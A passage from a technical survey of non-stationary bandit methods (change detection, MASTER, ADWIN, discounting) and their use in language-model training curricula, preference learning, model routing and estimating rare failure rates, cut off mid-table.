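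Qi and colleagues report that CUSUM-UCB and M-UCB have regret of order √(ΥT) up to logarithms, but require knowing a lower limit on the size of the changes, which is another unknown. GLR-klUCB doesn't need that limit, but its guarantee assumes that changes are not too close together. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024) point out in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* that this is hard to ensure over a long run.

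A test can't detect a change in an arm that the learner isn't playing, and UCB-1 rarely returns to a clearly worse arm. All three algorithms therefore spend a small fraction α of rounds on forced exploration, playing every arm regardless of its index. With three arms, α = 5% and a change that takes 62 rewards from an arm to detect, the delay is 62 × 3 / 0.05, or about 3,700 rounds.

A larger α shortens the delay but wastes more rounds. If a wasted round and a round of delay lose about the same reward, the total loss is lowest near α = √(186Υ/T), where 186 is 62 × 3. With four breakpoints in a million rounds, α is 2.7% and the delay is about 6,800 rounds. Choosing α this way requires knowing the number of breakpoints, even though the test itself doesn't use it.

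A false alarm from a change detector makes the learner discard good data and explore from scratch. If the detector misses a change, the learner is back to averaging its entire history.

### AdSwitch and MASTER

AdSwitch (Auer, Gajane and Ortner, 2019) does not need to know Υ. It plays the arms that could still be the best in turn and sets aside any that are clearly worse. From time to time it checks the set-aside arms in short bursts, and it bases the amount of checking on the number of changes it has already found.

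A burst that can detect a change of size ε takes about 1/ε² tries, with constants and logarithms left out. In each round, the algorithm starts such a burst with probability of about ε√(ℓ/T), where ℓ is one plus the number of changes found so far. It doesn't look for changes much smaller than the gap by which an arm trails, because they couldn't make that arm the best. Each try therefore costs at most about ε, and checking costs about

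ε√(ℓ/T) × 1/ε² × ε = √(ℓ/T)

per round, or √(ℓT) over the run. If a change of size ε does happen, it costs ε per round until the next suitable burst, which takes about 1/(ε√(ℓ/T)) rounds on average. That is a loss of √(T/ℓ) per change, or √(ℓT) for ℓ changes. Since ε cancels out of both costs, the algorithm can look for changes of many sizes at once without knowing which will occur.

The resulting regret is of order √(ΥT) up to logarithms, the same as for a well-tuned discount. Qi and colleagues note that Suk and Kpotufe (2022) later improved on this with a bound that counts only changes in which arm is best. Gerogiannis and colleagues report that GLR-klUCB significantly outperforms AdSwitch in practice.

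MASTER (Wei and Luo, 2021) extends the idea from bandits to reinforcement learning. It wraps around a base algorithm designed for fixed rewards. In each round, the base algorithm must supply an optimistic estimate of the best achievable reward, and its average shortfall from those estimates must shrink at a known rate ρ(t), which is at least 1/√t after t rounds. MASTER works as follows:

1. It takes a block of 2ⁿ rounds and divides it into intervals of every length 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 2ⁿ. It assigns a fresh copy of the base algorithm to each interval of length 2ᵐ with probability ρ(2ⁿ)/ρ(2ᵐ), so one copy always covers the whole block. If ρ(t) is 1/√t and the block has 1,024 rounds, then on average 8 of the 64 intervals of length 16 get a copy, and 2 of the 4 intervals of length 256.
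2. In each round, the copy with the shortest interval covering that round makes the choice. The other copies pause but keep their data.
3. When a copy finishes, Test 1 compares its average reward with the lowest optimistic estimate since the start of the block. If the reward is higher by more than a threshold, something has improved.
4. After every round, Test 2 compares the average reward in the block so far with the average optimistic estimate. If the reward is lower by more than a threshold, something has become worse.
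5. If either test finds a change, MASTER discards everything and starts a new block.

Like AdSwitch's short bursts, the short copies explore afresh often enough to find large improvements quickly, while the longer, rarer copies can find small ones.

Without being told Υ or V, MASTER has regret of at most order

min(√((Υ + 1)T), V^(1/3) T^(2/3) + √T)

up to logarithms. It therefore gets the better of the two known rates, whether the change comes in a few jumps or as slow drift. A discount tuned for one of these patterns can be badly wrong for the other. MASTER also works with several kinds of bandit and Markov decision process, provided the base algorithm meets the conditions.

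### MASTER at practical run lengths

The guarantee hides large constants, and Gerogiannis and colleagues worked out what they mean for the two tests. The threshold for Test 1 is

54 (log₂ T + 1) ln(T/δ) ρ(2ᵐ)

where δ is the allowed probability of failure. For Test 2, the factor is 18 instead of 54, and ρ depends on the length of the block so far. Rewards and estimates lie between 0 and 1, so the difference that each test measures can never exceed 1. But in a run of 100,000 rounds, even with δ close to 1, the lowest possible thresholds are about 35 for Test 1 and 12 for Test 2. Neither test can detect anything, however drastic the change.

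Gerogiannis and colleagues conclude that the tests can't trigger in a run of fewer than 1.24 billion rounds. That figure comes from Test 1. Test 2 has a lower threshold, and the same inequality then gives about 80 million rounds. Their claim therefore appears too strong for Test 2, although 80 million is still far more rounds than most bandit algorithms will ever run. Both figures understate how many rounds MASTER needs, because a useful guarantee requires a much smaller δ. With the settings Wei and Luo propose for a two-armed bandit, the minimum is 143 billion rounds.

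Longer runs don't fully solve the problem, because the thresholds are higher for short copies. In a run of a trillion rounds, a copy with fewer than about 3.7 billion rounds still can't trigger Test 1, so the short copies don't serve their purpose of catching large improvements quickly.

The regret bound is no more informative. In full it is at least

24 (log₂ T + 1) ln T · √T · (1 + 15 ln T)

which is about 270 million for a run of 100,000 rounds, where the regret cannot exceed 100,000. The bound stays above T until T reaches about 4 × 10¹⁴. A user could lower the thresholds by hand, but the proof would then no longer apply.

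To check the theory, Gerogiannis and colleagues simulated five-armed bandits over 100,000 rounds, averaging 4,000 runs for each setting. In the "uniform" problem, each breakpoint moves a random number of arms by 0.1 to 0.4. In the "worst-case" problem, the arms start almost equal, and at each breakpoint the worst arm becomes the best by 0.005 to 0.05. MASTER detected no changes in any setting. Its regret in the uniform problem was close to that of an algorithm that restarts with probability 5% in every round, and so discards all its data once every 20 rounds on average.

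Their alternative, QCD+UCB, adds the test from GLR-klUCB to UCB-1, without forced exploration. QCD stands for "quickest change detection". The table gives the average number of changes each detector declared when breakpoints arrived at random.

| Expected breakpoints | Uniform, GLR-klUCB | Uniform, QCD+UCB | Worst case, GLR-klUCB | Worst case, QCD+UCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,162 | 129 | 122 | 147 | 151 |
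| 1,000 | 137 | 140 | 79 | 110 |
| 316 | 99 | 104 | 45 | 79 |
| 100 | 54 | 58 | 21 | 37 |
| 32 | 24 | 25 | 6.1 | 11.8 |
| 10 | 8.9 | 9.2 | 1.5 | 3.8 |

When there were about ten sizable changes, the detectors flagged nearly all of them. When there were more than 3,000, or about one every 32 rounds, they flagged about 4%. The changes in the worst-case problem are small, and the detectors flagged few of them even when they were thousands of rounds apart. Some of the flagged changes may have been false alarms.

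The detection algorithms had lower regret than MASTER, and usually lower than a random-restart algorithm whose restart rate was based on the true frequency of breakpoints. QCD+UCB did better than GLR-klUCB, but this is weak evidence against forced exploration because the worst-case problem keeps the arms close together, with a typical spread of about 0.11 once each arm has been the best. If an arm trails by that much, UCB-1 would still try it hundreds of times in 9,000 rounds, so forced exploration adds little. It matters more when an arm is clearly bad for a long time and then improves.

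The experiment also doesn't compare detection with discounting, since it included neither discounted UCB nor sliding-window UCB. It does show that a simpler method with a weaker guarantee can perform better over 100,000 rounds than a method whose guarantee requires no prior knowledge.

### Windows that grow until the data disagree

An adaptive window grows while rewards appear stable and shrinks when they don't. The best-known method is ADWIN, which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published in 2007. After each new reward, it considers ways to split the current window into an older part with n₀ rewards and a newer part with n₁. It drops old data if the two averages differ by more than

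√(ln(4n/δ) / (2m)), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

Here n is the length of the window, and δ limits the chance of a false alarm. ADWIN stores totals for groups of rewards, with larger groups for older data, so its storage grows only with the logarithm of n.

In the running example, suppose the success rate on logic puzzles has been 0.2 for 10,000 rounds and jumps to 0.8. With δ = 0.01, ADWIN drops the old data after about 21 new rewards. A discounted average with γ = 0.99 takes 69 rounds to get halfway to the new rate. If the success rate doesn't change, ADWIN's window keeps growing and the noise in its average keeps falling, while the noise in an average with a fixed discount levels off.

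ADWIN does less well under steady drift, because it drops old rewards only when there is strong evidence of a change. If the success rate climbs by 0.001 per round, the averages of the two halves of an n-round window differ by 0.0005n. Ignoring noise, this difference first exceeds the threshold when n is about 460. The estimate then lags by about 0.23, while the best fixed window, of 79 rounds, has a typical error of 0.07. Apart from the logarithm, both window lengths are proportional to d^(−2/3), where d is the drift per round, so ADWIN's window adjusts correctly to the speed of the drift. But it is about six times too long, because the threshold is high enough to make mistaken cuts rare.

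Alessio Mazzetto and Eli Upfal (2023) developed a related method for learning from data whose distribution drifts by an unknown amount. It starts with a window of recent data and keeps doubling it as long as the estimates from the longer and shorter windows differ by no more than the expected noise. A larger difference means that drift has exceeded the noise, and a longer window would probably make the estimate worse. Without estimating the drift, the method achieves an error almost as low as if the drift were known in advance.

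Both methods rely on data continuing to arrive. In a bandit, an adaptive window can track the arm the learner is playing, but, like a change detector, it needs forced exploration to detect an improvement in an arm the learner rarely plays.

### Choosing a discount on simulated changes

A less ambitious approach is to choose γ by testing it on changes like those expected in use. Shteingart and colleagues did this for NCCL-BOT, their bandit for choosing how GPUs exchange data. They couldn't wait for real changes, so they created them from recorded transfer times. Each run lasted 100 steps, under one of three conditions:

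- Nothing changes.
- The fastest and slowest arms swap their recorded times at step 50.
- The same two arms swap gradually between steps 35 and 65, with a rising probability that each draws from the other's times.

γ was chosen using only data from clusters of 4 or 8 nodes and then tested on other data, mostly from clusters of 16 or 32. This separation matters because trying many values of γ on the test data and reporting the best one overstates how well it works.

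The losses under change were more than ten times as large as those without it, so minimizing the plain average would have given almost all the weight to the losses under change. Suppose one γ loses 1.0% when nothing changes and 6.6% after a swap, while another loses 1.5% and 6.0%. The second has the lower average, even though its loss is 50% larger when nothing changes, which is the most common case. Shteingart and colleagues instead divided each loss by the lowest loss that any of the 18 tested values achieved under the same condition, then averaged the three ratios. If the two values in the example were the only choices, the first would be better by this measure.

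The discount was chosen separately for UCB-1 and for softmax, which picks arms at random but favors those with higher estimated rewards. Softmax used γ = 0.85, a memory length of only about 7 tries, and UCB-1 used γ = 0.995, a memory length of 200. Results are given as the extra transfer time compared with always using the fastest arm, including after a swap.

| Method | No change | Abrupt swap | Gradual swap |
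|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in cost model, which never learns | 5.99% | 45.0% | 44.6% |
| Softmax, no discount | 0.93% | 31.6% | 32.0% |
| Softmax, γ = 0.85 | 1.07% | 5.96% | 13.1% |
| UCB-1, no discount | 1.00% | 6.60% | 10.9% |
| UCB-1, γ = 0.995 | 1.16% | 5.88% | 10.7% |

Discounting cut softmax's loss after an abrupt swap by a factor of more than five, and made it only 0.14 percentage points worse when nothing changed. It made little difference for UCB-1. Shteingart and colleagues attribute this to their version of UCB-1, which updates its reward estimate with a step size that shrinks more slowly than the 1/n of a plain average. After 100 tries, a new reward still moves the estimate five times as far as it would move a plain average. The discount therefore applies only to the counts, not to the reward estimate. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because they didn't test UCB-1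 with a plain average on changing rewards.

A constant step of 0.2 did even better, with a loss of 2.92% after an abrupt swap, but they had picked that value on the test data. The step of 0.1, which they chose on the training data, lost 4.38%. When nothing changed, which of the two steps did better depended on how the simulation handled the slow first few uses of each arm. So a discount chosen by simulation can depend on details unrelated to the rate of change.

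The main weakness of the procedure is that the training and test runs have the same pattern of change. Separating the training and test data shows that γ carries over to larger clusters, but not that it would work if changes came every 20 steps or every 10,000. Shteingart and colleagues caution that their conclusions apply only to a single change within 100 steps. Swapping the best and worst arms also favors algorithms that explore a lot, because the new best arm is the one with the least data.

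### When a fixed discount is enough

Shteingart and colleagues decided against change detection because their runs, at 100 steps each, were too short. For changes as large as their swaps, M-UCB's formula gives a window of several hundred to more than a thousand rewards per arm. They expect detection and methods such as AdSwitch and MASTER to become the natural choice for runs of about 10,000 steps or more. For MASTER, this looks far too optimistic given the thresholds that Gerogiannis and colleagues calculated.

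A fixed discount also suits frequent, small or gradual changes, because it adjusts the estimate without first having to detect a change. If a success rate falls by 0.05 after 10,000 stable rounds, ADWIN with δ = 0.01 needs about 4,500 new rewards before it drops the old data. A discounted average with a memory of 1,000 rewards makes 63% of the correction after 1,000 new rewards. Wang and colleagues note that gradual weighting can do better than hard restarts in experiments with drifting rewards.

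Detecting changes works better than using a fixed discount when changes are large and the stable periods between them last much longer than detection takes. The learner can then use all the data from a stable period, whereas with a fixed discount it would keep discarding good evidence and having to collect it again. This advantage is greatest if the learner already sees regular results from every arm that matters, because detection then needs little or no forced exploration.

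A program that faces both drift and sudden jumps can apply a mild discount for the drift and use a test to reset its estimates after a large jump. In language-model training, it can also measure how much the model has changed since each reward was recorded and discount old rewards accordingly, without having to infer the change from the rewards.

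## Discounted reward estimates in training and serving language models

Much of today's language-model training uses problems whose answers a program can check, such as math problems with known results. The model attempts a problem, the checker scores the attempt 1 or 0, and the training algorithm makes successful attempts more likely. Each update shifts the model's success rates, even on problems outside the batch. Most bandit theory assumes that rewards change independently of what the learner does. McKenzie, Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Manifold Bandits*, point out that in this kind of training the learner's own choices cause much of the change.

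A training program has good reason to track the model's success rate on each problem anyway. A popular algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt each problem several times and compares each attempt's score with the group's average. If every attempt gets the same score, all the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. With a success rate of p and eight attempts, this happens with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸, which is under 1% at p = 0.5, 43% at p = 0.9 and 92% at p = 0.99. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (Xu and Ding, 2025) reports a GRPO run in which the share of attempts in such groups rose from roughly 60% to over 80%.

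One remedy, dynamic sampling, generates attempts for more problems than the batch can hold and discards the problems whose attempts all get the same score. This works, but generating attempts takes a lot of compute. A discounted average of past scores can predict which problems are worth attempting with almost no extra compute, since training has already produced the scores.

### Choosing among categories of problems

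Researchers used bandits to choose training material before this kind of training existed. In 2017, Alex Graves and colleagues used one to decide which task a neural network should train on next, with a measure of how much the network had just learned as the reward.

Self-Evolving Curriculum, the program by Chen and colleagues that treats problem categories as arms, follows the same plan. Its reward is the average absolute advantage, because the size of the update that an attempt causes is roughly proportional to the attempt's absolute advantage. After each training step, the program updates the value of every category in the batch:

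new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × latest reward

This is a discounted average with a discount factor of 1 − α, applied only when the program picks a category. The program uses no confidence bonus. It picks categories at random with a softmax, which gives each one a probability proportional to e^(value/temperature).

Suppose the model now solves 99% of algebra problems, 50% of coding problems and 20% of logic puzzles. If all problems within a category are equally hard, the values settle near 0.2 for algebra, 1 for coding and 0.8 for logic. At a temperature of 0.5, the program would draw 11% of its problems from algebra, 53% from coding and 36% from logic. It draws fewer problems from a category the model has mastered, but never stops drawing from it entirely.

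Chen and colleagues trained models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters on puzzles from the three easiest levels, then tested them on a harder level. The puzzles were Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target; Zebra, logic puzzles about who lives where; and ARC-1D, in which the model finds the rule behind a few examples. The researchers also trained the models on MATH, a set of competition problems, and tested them on AIME24, a hard math contest. The table compares random selection with the bandit.

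| Test | 3B, random | 3B, bandit | 7B, random | 7B, bandit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, hardest level | 47.9% | 54.2% | 56.6% | 55.5% |
| Zebra, hardest level | 28.5% | 34.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| ARC-1D, hardest level | 31.3% | 38.1% | 43.6% | 41.8% |
| AIME24 | 7.5% | 10.0% | 13.8% | 17.5% |

The 3B model improved on all four tests, but for the 7B model random selection was slightly better on two of the three puzzles. AIME24 has only 30 problems, with eight attempts at each, so the 3B model's gain there is six more correct attempts out of 240. The comparison tests the curriculum as a whole, so it can't separate the effect of forgetting from the effect of choosing categories by their value.

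The program draws problems at random within a category, so it can't pick out the most useful ones. If the model always solves 80% of the problems in a category and solves each of the others half the time, the category's value is only 0.2, even though those others are as useful as any.

### Choosing individual problems

Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompt Difficulty Be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning*, made every problem, or prompt, an arm of its own. Their method, MoPPS, keeps a Beta distribution over each prompt's success rate, starting from a uniform one. Each training step goes as follows:

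1. The program takes a random set of candidate prompts and draws one value from each prompt's distribution, as in Thompson sampling.
2. It trains on the prompts whose draws are closest to 0.5, with eight attempts at each.
3. For each prompt it trained on, it multiplies both parameters of the Beta distribution by γ, adds 1 − γ to each, and then adds the new successes to one and the new failures to the other.

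The added 1 − γ keeps the distribution from shrinking below its uniform starting point. Qu and colleagues used γ = 0.5 for Countdown and for geometry problems, which gives a memory length of only two visits. The estimate is less noisy than that suggests because each visit brings eight attempts. The earlier formula, (1 + γ)/(1 − γ), gives an effective sample size of 3 visits, or 24 attempts, so a success rate near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.1.

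Discounting also limits how far repeated failures can push a prompt's estimated success rate toward zero. After one visit with no successes, the distribution is Beta(1, 9), and about 1% of its draws exceed 0.4. With γ = 0.5, further failed visits can move it only as far as Beta(1, 17), for which about one draw in 5,900 exceeds 0.4. Without discounting, ten failed visits would give Beta(1, 81), and the program would practically never select the prompt again. But the distribution changes only when the program trains on the prompt. The estimate for a neglected prompt therefore doesn't become more uncertain with time, even though the model may since have learned to solve it. Raj and Kalyani had pointed out the same weakness in Dynamic Thompson Sampling.

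On Countdown, a 3B model learned up to 1.8 times as fast with MoPPS as with uniform sampling.

| Method | Countdown | Harder Countdown | Attempts generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 69.9% | 39.4% | 246,000 |
| Dynamic sampling | 75.0% | 47.7% | 1,141,000 |
| MoPPS | 74.5% | 47.0% | 246,000 |

MoPPS nearly matched dynamic sampling with about a fifth of the attempts (21%, by Qu and colleagues' count).

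They also tested the discount by itself, which is rare in this literature. In the same Countdown setup, performance dropped significantly with γ = 1, which keeps all past results at full weight. It also dropped with γ = 0, which uses only the latest visit and made the estimates unstable. This is good evidence for some discounting, but it comes from one task and one model.

Training on MATH with MoPPS instead of uniform sampling raised a 1.5B model's accuracy on AIME24 from 26.5% to 32.9%, a relative gain of 24%. Qu and colleagues used no discounting for MATH (they set γ to 1) because the success rates were fairly stable there. The model solved 77% of a standard set of MATH problems before training and 85% afterward, so there was little room for drift. The estimates still needed some updating. In a variant that measured every prompt only once, at the start, accuracy got worse late in training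 and the estimates matched actual success rates less and less.

Qu and colleagues also prove a bound on the error of the estimate. If success rates move by at most δ per step, the error ε after an update satisfies, with high probability,

new ε < γ(old ε + δ) + (1 − γ)/2 + η

where η allows for noise in the eight attempts. Applied repeatedly, this settles at 1/2 + (γδ + η)/(1 − γ). An estimate fixed at 0.5 could never be off by more than 1/2, so in the long run the theorem guarantees nothing. The measurements are more convincing. The rank correlation between predicted and observed success rates rose above 0.5 in every task and then stayed high.

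### What later curricula changed

When each of tens of thousands of problems has its own average, most of the averages are based on few results. *Actor-Curator* (Gu, Light and colleagues, 2026) replaces the averages with a second, smaller language model, the curator, which reads a problem and scores how useful it would be for training, so it can score problems the main model has never attempted. The curator trains on new results at every step, and a penalty limits how far its choices can move from the previous step's. The method does not explicitly discount old rewards.

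They also changed the reward. A problem whose answer key is random would have a success rate near 0.5 and a high absolute advantage forever, although there is nothing to learn from it. The curator's reward is instead an estimate of how much the latest update improved the model on that problem. The program takes the attempts it has already generated, asks how much more or less likely the updated model is to produce each one, and averages those ratios multiplied by the advantages. Suppose four of eight attempts succeeded, with advantages of +0.5 for the successes and −0.5 for the failures. If the update made each success 10% more likely and each failure 10% less likely, the estimated improvement is

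(4 × 1.1 × 0.5 − 4 × 0.9 × 0.5) / 8 = 0.05

or five percentage points. Gu and colleagues prove that a version of the method has dynamic regret of order V^(1/3) T^(2/3), the rate that Besbes and colleagues showed to be the best possible under a variation budget, though their definition of regret leaves out the cost of uniform exploration.

Their experiments included Self-Evolving Curriculum, which provides a check on it by another team. The figures are the best scores a 3B model reached within 100 training steps.

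| Test | Uniform sampling | Self-Evolving Curriculum | Actor-Curator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 44.7% | 58.9% | 62.1% |
| Zebra | 35.1% | 36.0% | 37.6% |
| ARC-1D | 26.7% | 27.9% | 36.4% |
| MATH500 | 83.0% | 81.0% | 81.0% |
| AIME24 | 23.3% | 20.0% | 30.0% |

Self-Evolving Curriculum clearly beat uniform sampling on Countdown, barely beat it on the other two puzzles, and did worse on both math tests. Actor-Curator did better on every puzzle but also scored below uniform sampling on MATH500, and its lead on AIME24 was two problems out of 30. Taking the best of several test scores favors methods whose scores fluctuate. The curator added about 9% to the training time.

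McKenzie and colleagues' *Manifold Bandits* keeps an explicit record for each prompt but discounts it more after a surprising result, whereas MoPPS uses the same γ whether or not the result was expected. For each prompt, the program estimates how much useful variation in scores the prompt will produce and tracks the uncertainty of that estimate. Surprise, s, is the gap between the observed and estimated variation, divided by the uncertainty. The program multiplies the old record's weight by e^(−s²) before averaging in the new observation, which has a weight of 1.

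Suppose the expected variation is 0.8, the uncertainty is 0.1, and the old record has a weight of 8. An observation of 0.7 has a surprise of −1, which cuts the old weight to 2.9 and moves the estimate to about 0.77. An observation of 0.6 has a surprise of −2, which cuts the old weight to 0.15 and moves the estimate to 0.63. Without this rule, the estimate would be 0.78. A result two standard deviations from the expected one thus removes nearly all of the old record's weight. A program should do this after a real jump in the model's ability, but with only a handful of attempts per visit, luck can also produce surprises this large.

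Two further changes deal with neglected prompts. First, the estimate for a prompt becomes more uncertain the longer the prompt goes unused, which doesn't happen in MoPPS. Second, the program arranges prompts in a tree, grouping those that the model represents similarly internally. It chooses a branch, then a smaller branch, then a prompt, and each result updates the estimates for the branches above that prompt. If the model improves on one geometry problem, the program can therefore return to other geometry problems it had stopped choosing.

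McKenzie and colleagues trained 4B and 8B models on about 17,000 math problems. The adaptive methods raised the share of prompts that produced any update by roughly 40% relative to uniform sampling, and they used much less computing time than dynamic sampling. No sampling method was best on every test. In the 8B comparison, the tree method did well on a set of graduate-level science questions but was somewhat less accurate on several of the math tests. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the math tests don't measure what the model gained from the rarer kinds of problems, but the method may also just not be better at math. Under either explanation, some prompts with success rates near 50% are more worth practicing than others, and estimating success rates more accurately won't identify which ones.

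### A discounted record as the baseline

GRPO compares each attempt with others at the same problem to get a baseline. In this family of algorithms, the update from an attempt is proportional to its advantage, which is the reward minus the baseline. If the model nearly always solves a problem, another success should change the model little and a failure should change it a lot. The ideal baseline is close to the model's current success rate on that problem, which GRPO estimates again from each new group of attempts.

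Xu and Ding's method, Single-stream Policy Optimization (SPO), makes only one attempt per prompt and takes the baseline from a discounted record of earlier attempts. The record consists of a count of successes and a count of failures. Before adding a new result, the program multiplies both counts by

2^(−D / D_half)

where D measures how far the model has moved since it last attempted that prompt. More exactly, D is the KL divergence between the two versions of the model, a standard measure of how differently they distribute probability over answers. D_half is the distance at which old results lose half their weight. The record therefore ages with the model's movement instead of the number of rounds.

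Suppose a prompt has 6 successes and 2 failures, which gives an estimate of 0.75. The model has moved by D_half since the last attempt, and it now fails on this prompt.

1. The program computes the advantage from the old estimate, 0 − 0.75 = −0.75.
2. It halves the record to 3 successes and 1 failure.
3. It adds the new failure, for a record of 3 and 2 and a new estimate of 0.60.

Without discounting, the record would be 6 and 3 and the estimate 0.67. The baseline comes from before the attempt and doesn't depend on its outcome, so subtracting it doesn't bias the update.

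For the same reason, an outdated baseline does less harm here than in a bandit. It makes the updates noisier but doesn't bias them. If the true success rate is p and the baseline is b, the mean squared advantage is p(1 − p) + (b − p)². For a prompt whose success rate has risen to 0.8, this is 0.16 with a correct baseline, 0.52 with a baseline still at 0.2, and 0.80 with no baseline. In Xu and Ding's run, the tracked baseline cut the variance by nearly half compared with raw rewards.

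Xu and Ding also limit the discount factor to between 0.875 and 0.96, or memory lengths of 8 to 25 attempts, a restriction the example leaves out. With a factor of 0.875 instead of 0.5, the failure in the example lowers the estimate only to 0.66, close to the estimate without discounting. The factor varies with the model's movement only when D is between about 6% and 19% of D_half. Below that range the record still loses 4% of its weight per visit, and above it the record loses 12.5% however far the model has moved. Even if the model has changed completely since the program last visited a prompt, the old results take more than five visits to lose half their weight.

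Xu and Ding compared SPO with GRPO by training an 8B model that could run Python code, with the same number of attempts per batch. SPO's gain was mostly in majority votes. On five math contests, the model's most common answer in 32 attempts was correct for 63.8% of problems with SPO and 60.4% with GRPO. Single attempts were correct 56.0% of the time with SPO and 55.7% with GRPO, and on AIME24 GRPO was ahead by 77.6% to 74.9%.

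They also report that SPO can fill a batch 4.35 times as fast when attempts vary a lot in length, because a slow attempt doesn't hold up a group. That number comes from a small simulation in which SPO started 48 attempts and kept the 24 that finished first, which would leave out many of the long ones. The speedup doesn't measure the effect of the discount.

In Xu and Ding's other, smaller-scale tests, performance fell sharply without the tracker. A version whose tracker started empty, instead of from eight trial attempts per prompt, was unstable early on and never fully caught up. SPO also beat A*-PO, an earlier method that computes its baseline once before training, which suggests that the baseline should be updated as the model changes. But A*-PO differs from SPO in other ways too, and none of the tests turned off the discounting while keeping the tracker. The Countdown test by Qu and colleagues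 is still better evidence about the effect of discounting alone.

The tracker also decides how often each prompt comes up. If v is a prompt's estimated success rate, SPO samples it with a weight of

√(v(1 − v)) + 0.05

so prompts near 50% come up most often and every prompt keeps a minimum weight. SPO's batches contain 2,048 prompts. Suppose there are 10,000 prompts in total with an average weight of 0.4.

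| Estimated success rate | Weight | Average steps between visits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 3.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 5.6 |
| 0.99 | 0.15 | 13 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 39 |

Uniform sampling would draw each prompt about once every 5 steps. Under SPO's rule, a prompt that the model solves 99% of the time is drawn about once every 13 steps, roughly a quarter as often as one it solves 50% of the time. The model fails on only one in a hundred of those draws, so a failure would occur about once every 1,300 steps on average. The MATH run with the 1.5B model in Qu and colleagues' experiments lasted about 360 steps.

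### Learning from preferences that drift

Many qualities of an answer, such as tone or level of detail, have no automatic checker, so developers train on people's choices between pairs of answers. These choices can go out of date even if the model doesn't change. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method for such data, raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, compared with a reference copy of the model. It gives a pair from two years ago the same weight as one from yesterday.

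In 2024 Seongho Son and colleagues proposed non-stationary DPO, which multiplies each preference pair's contribution to the training loss by γ raised to the pair's age. Because the dataset is fixed in advance, there is no exploration, and choosing γ involves only a tradeoff between noise and reliance on outdated evidence.

Suppose a company has two years of user choices between brief and detailed answers, with the same number every month. Users preferred the brief answer 80% of the time for the first 18 months and 20% of the time for the last six. A model fitted to all the pairs equally would learn a 65% preference for brief answers, even though users now prefer detailed ones. Discounting older pairs by γ = 0.95 per month lowers the figure to 58%, so the model would still favor brief answers. With γ = 0.8, the figure is 36%, so the model would favor detailed answers, but it would rely mostly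 on about the last five months of data.

Son and colleagues tested the method on existing preference datasets that they modified to simulate drift. Models trained with the discount did considerably better under drift than models trained with methods that ignore time, and about as well when preferences stayed the same. Sensible values of γ are easier to identify with simulated drift than with real drift, because the experimenters know when and how preferences changed.

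### Routing requests among models

A service may have several trained models and choose one for each request. The expensive models are usually better, but a cheap one is good enough for many requests. *ParetoBandit* (Taberner-Miller, 2026) describes a router that makes this choice. Taberner-Miller knew of no earlier published router that used explicit discounting or a sliding window to handle unannounced changes in a model's quality.

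ParetoBandit is a linear bandit with a separate set of weights for each model. It turns every request into 26 numbers that summarize the text, predicts the quality of each model's answer, and sends the request to the model with the highest

predicted quality + confidence bonus − penalty × cost

The discount factor γ is 0.997 per request, which gives a memory length of about 333 requests. If a heavily used model suddenly gets worse, the estimate of its quality moves halfway to the new value after about 230 requests. The operator specifies how quickly the router should adapt, and a tuning procedure chooses γ and the size of the bonus together, because faster forgetting also makes the router explore more.

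The router discounts a model's data only when a new rating for that model arrives, and then applies the discount for every request since the model's previous rating. In between, it increases an idle model's bonus directly. Taberner-Miller presents this increase as an addition to forgetting, but in her algorithm it mainly supplies the growth that discounting after every request would have produced. The bonus is 1.6 times its original size after 333 idle requests and stops growing after about 1,760, at 14 times. This limit keeps the router from sending requests to an expensive model just because that model has been idle for a long time.

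The cost penalty uses a separate discounted average of spending, with a memory length of 20 requests. The penalty rises when this average exceeds the operator's ceiling and falls when the average is below it. Forgetting makes the bonuses grow, which would drive up spending without this adjustment.

Taberner-Miller tested the router on 1,824 requests from nine public benchmarks, with three models whose prices differed by a factor of about 530. Another language model rated the answers on a scale from 0 to 1. She reports the following:

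- Spending stayed within 0.4% of the ceiling, although the paper elsewhere gives about 4% as the largest overshoot in any condition.
- Adapting to changes in price and quality raised the average rating by up to 0.071.
- The router learned where to use a newly added model within about 142 requests.

A version of the bandit without the spending control also detected the drop in one model's quality, but it spent up to 6.9 times the target. Controlling costs was therefore at least as important as forgetting. The test lasted only between five and six memory lengths, so it provides little evidence of how the router would handle months of slow drift.

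User ratings may arrive hours after an answer. ParetoBandit stores the summary of each request so that it can still use a late rating, but the published update gives that rating full weight when it arrives. A rating that arrives 1,000 requests late therefore counts as new evidence, although it would have only 5% of its original weight by then if it had arrived immediately.

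## Detecting rare failures with a short memory

ParetoBandit's memory of 333 requests is long enough to reveal a general drop in a model's quality, but far too short to detect a model that answers dangerously once in 10,000 requests and normally otherwise. An operator could monitor failures by scoring each answer 1 if it is a failure and 0 if it isn't, then using a discounted average of the scores to estimate the failure rate. With failures this rare, however, the memory usually contains none.

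### A failure rate that stays the same

If each trial fails independently with probability 1 in 10,000, a sliding window of 1,000 trials contains no failures about 90% of the time (0.9999^1000), and the estimated failure rate is then zero. After a failure, the estimate is at least 1 in 1,000, ten times the true rate, for the next 1,000 trials.

The discounted average with γ = 0.999 does little better. Each failure enters with weight 0.001, which halves every 693 trials. The estimate jumps to at least ten times the true rate after a failure, takes about 2,300 trials to fall back to it, and then decays toward zero until the next failure, on average 10,000 trials after the last. The estimate is correct on average over a long run, but it is below the true rate about 79% of the time. Its standard deviation, from the variance formula given earlier, is 2.2 in 10,000, more than twice the true rate.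 Reducing the standard deviation to a tenth of the rate would require a memory length of about 500,000.

Statisticians have a quick way to express how little a clean record proves, called the rule of three. If n trials contain no failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The 3 comes from asking which failure rate p would leave all n trials clean only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so pn ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3

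| Trials | Chance of no failure if the rate is 1 in 10,000 | Upper limit on the rate if there is no failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 300 in 10,000 |
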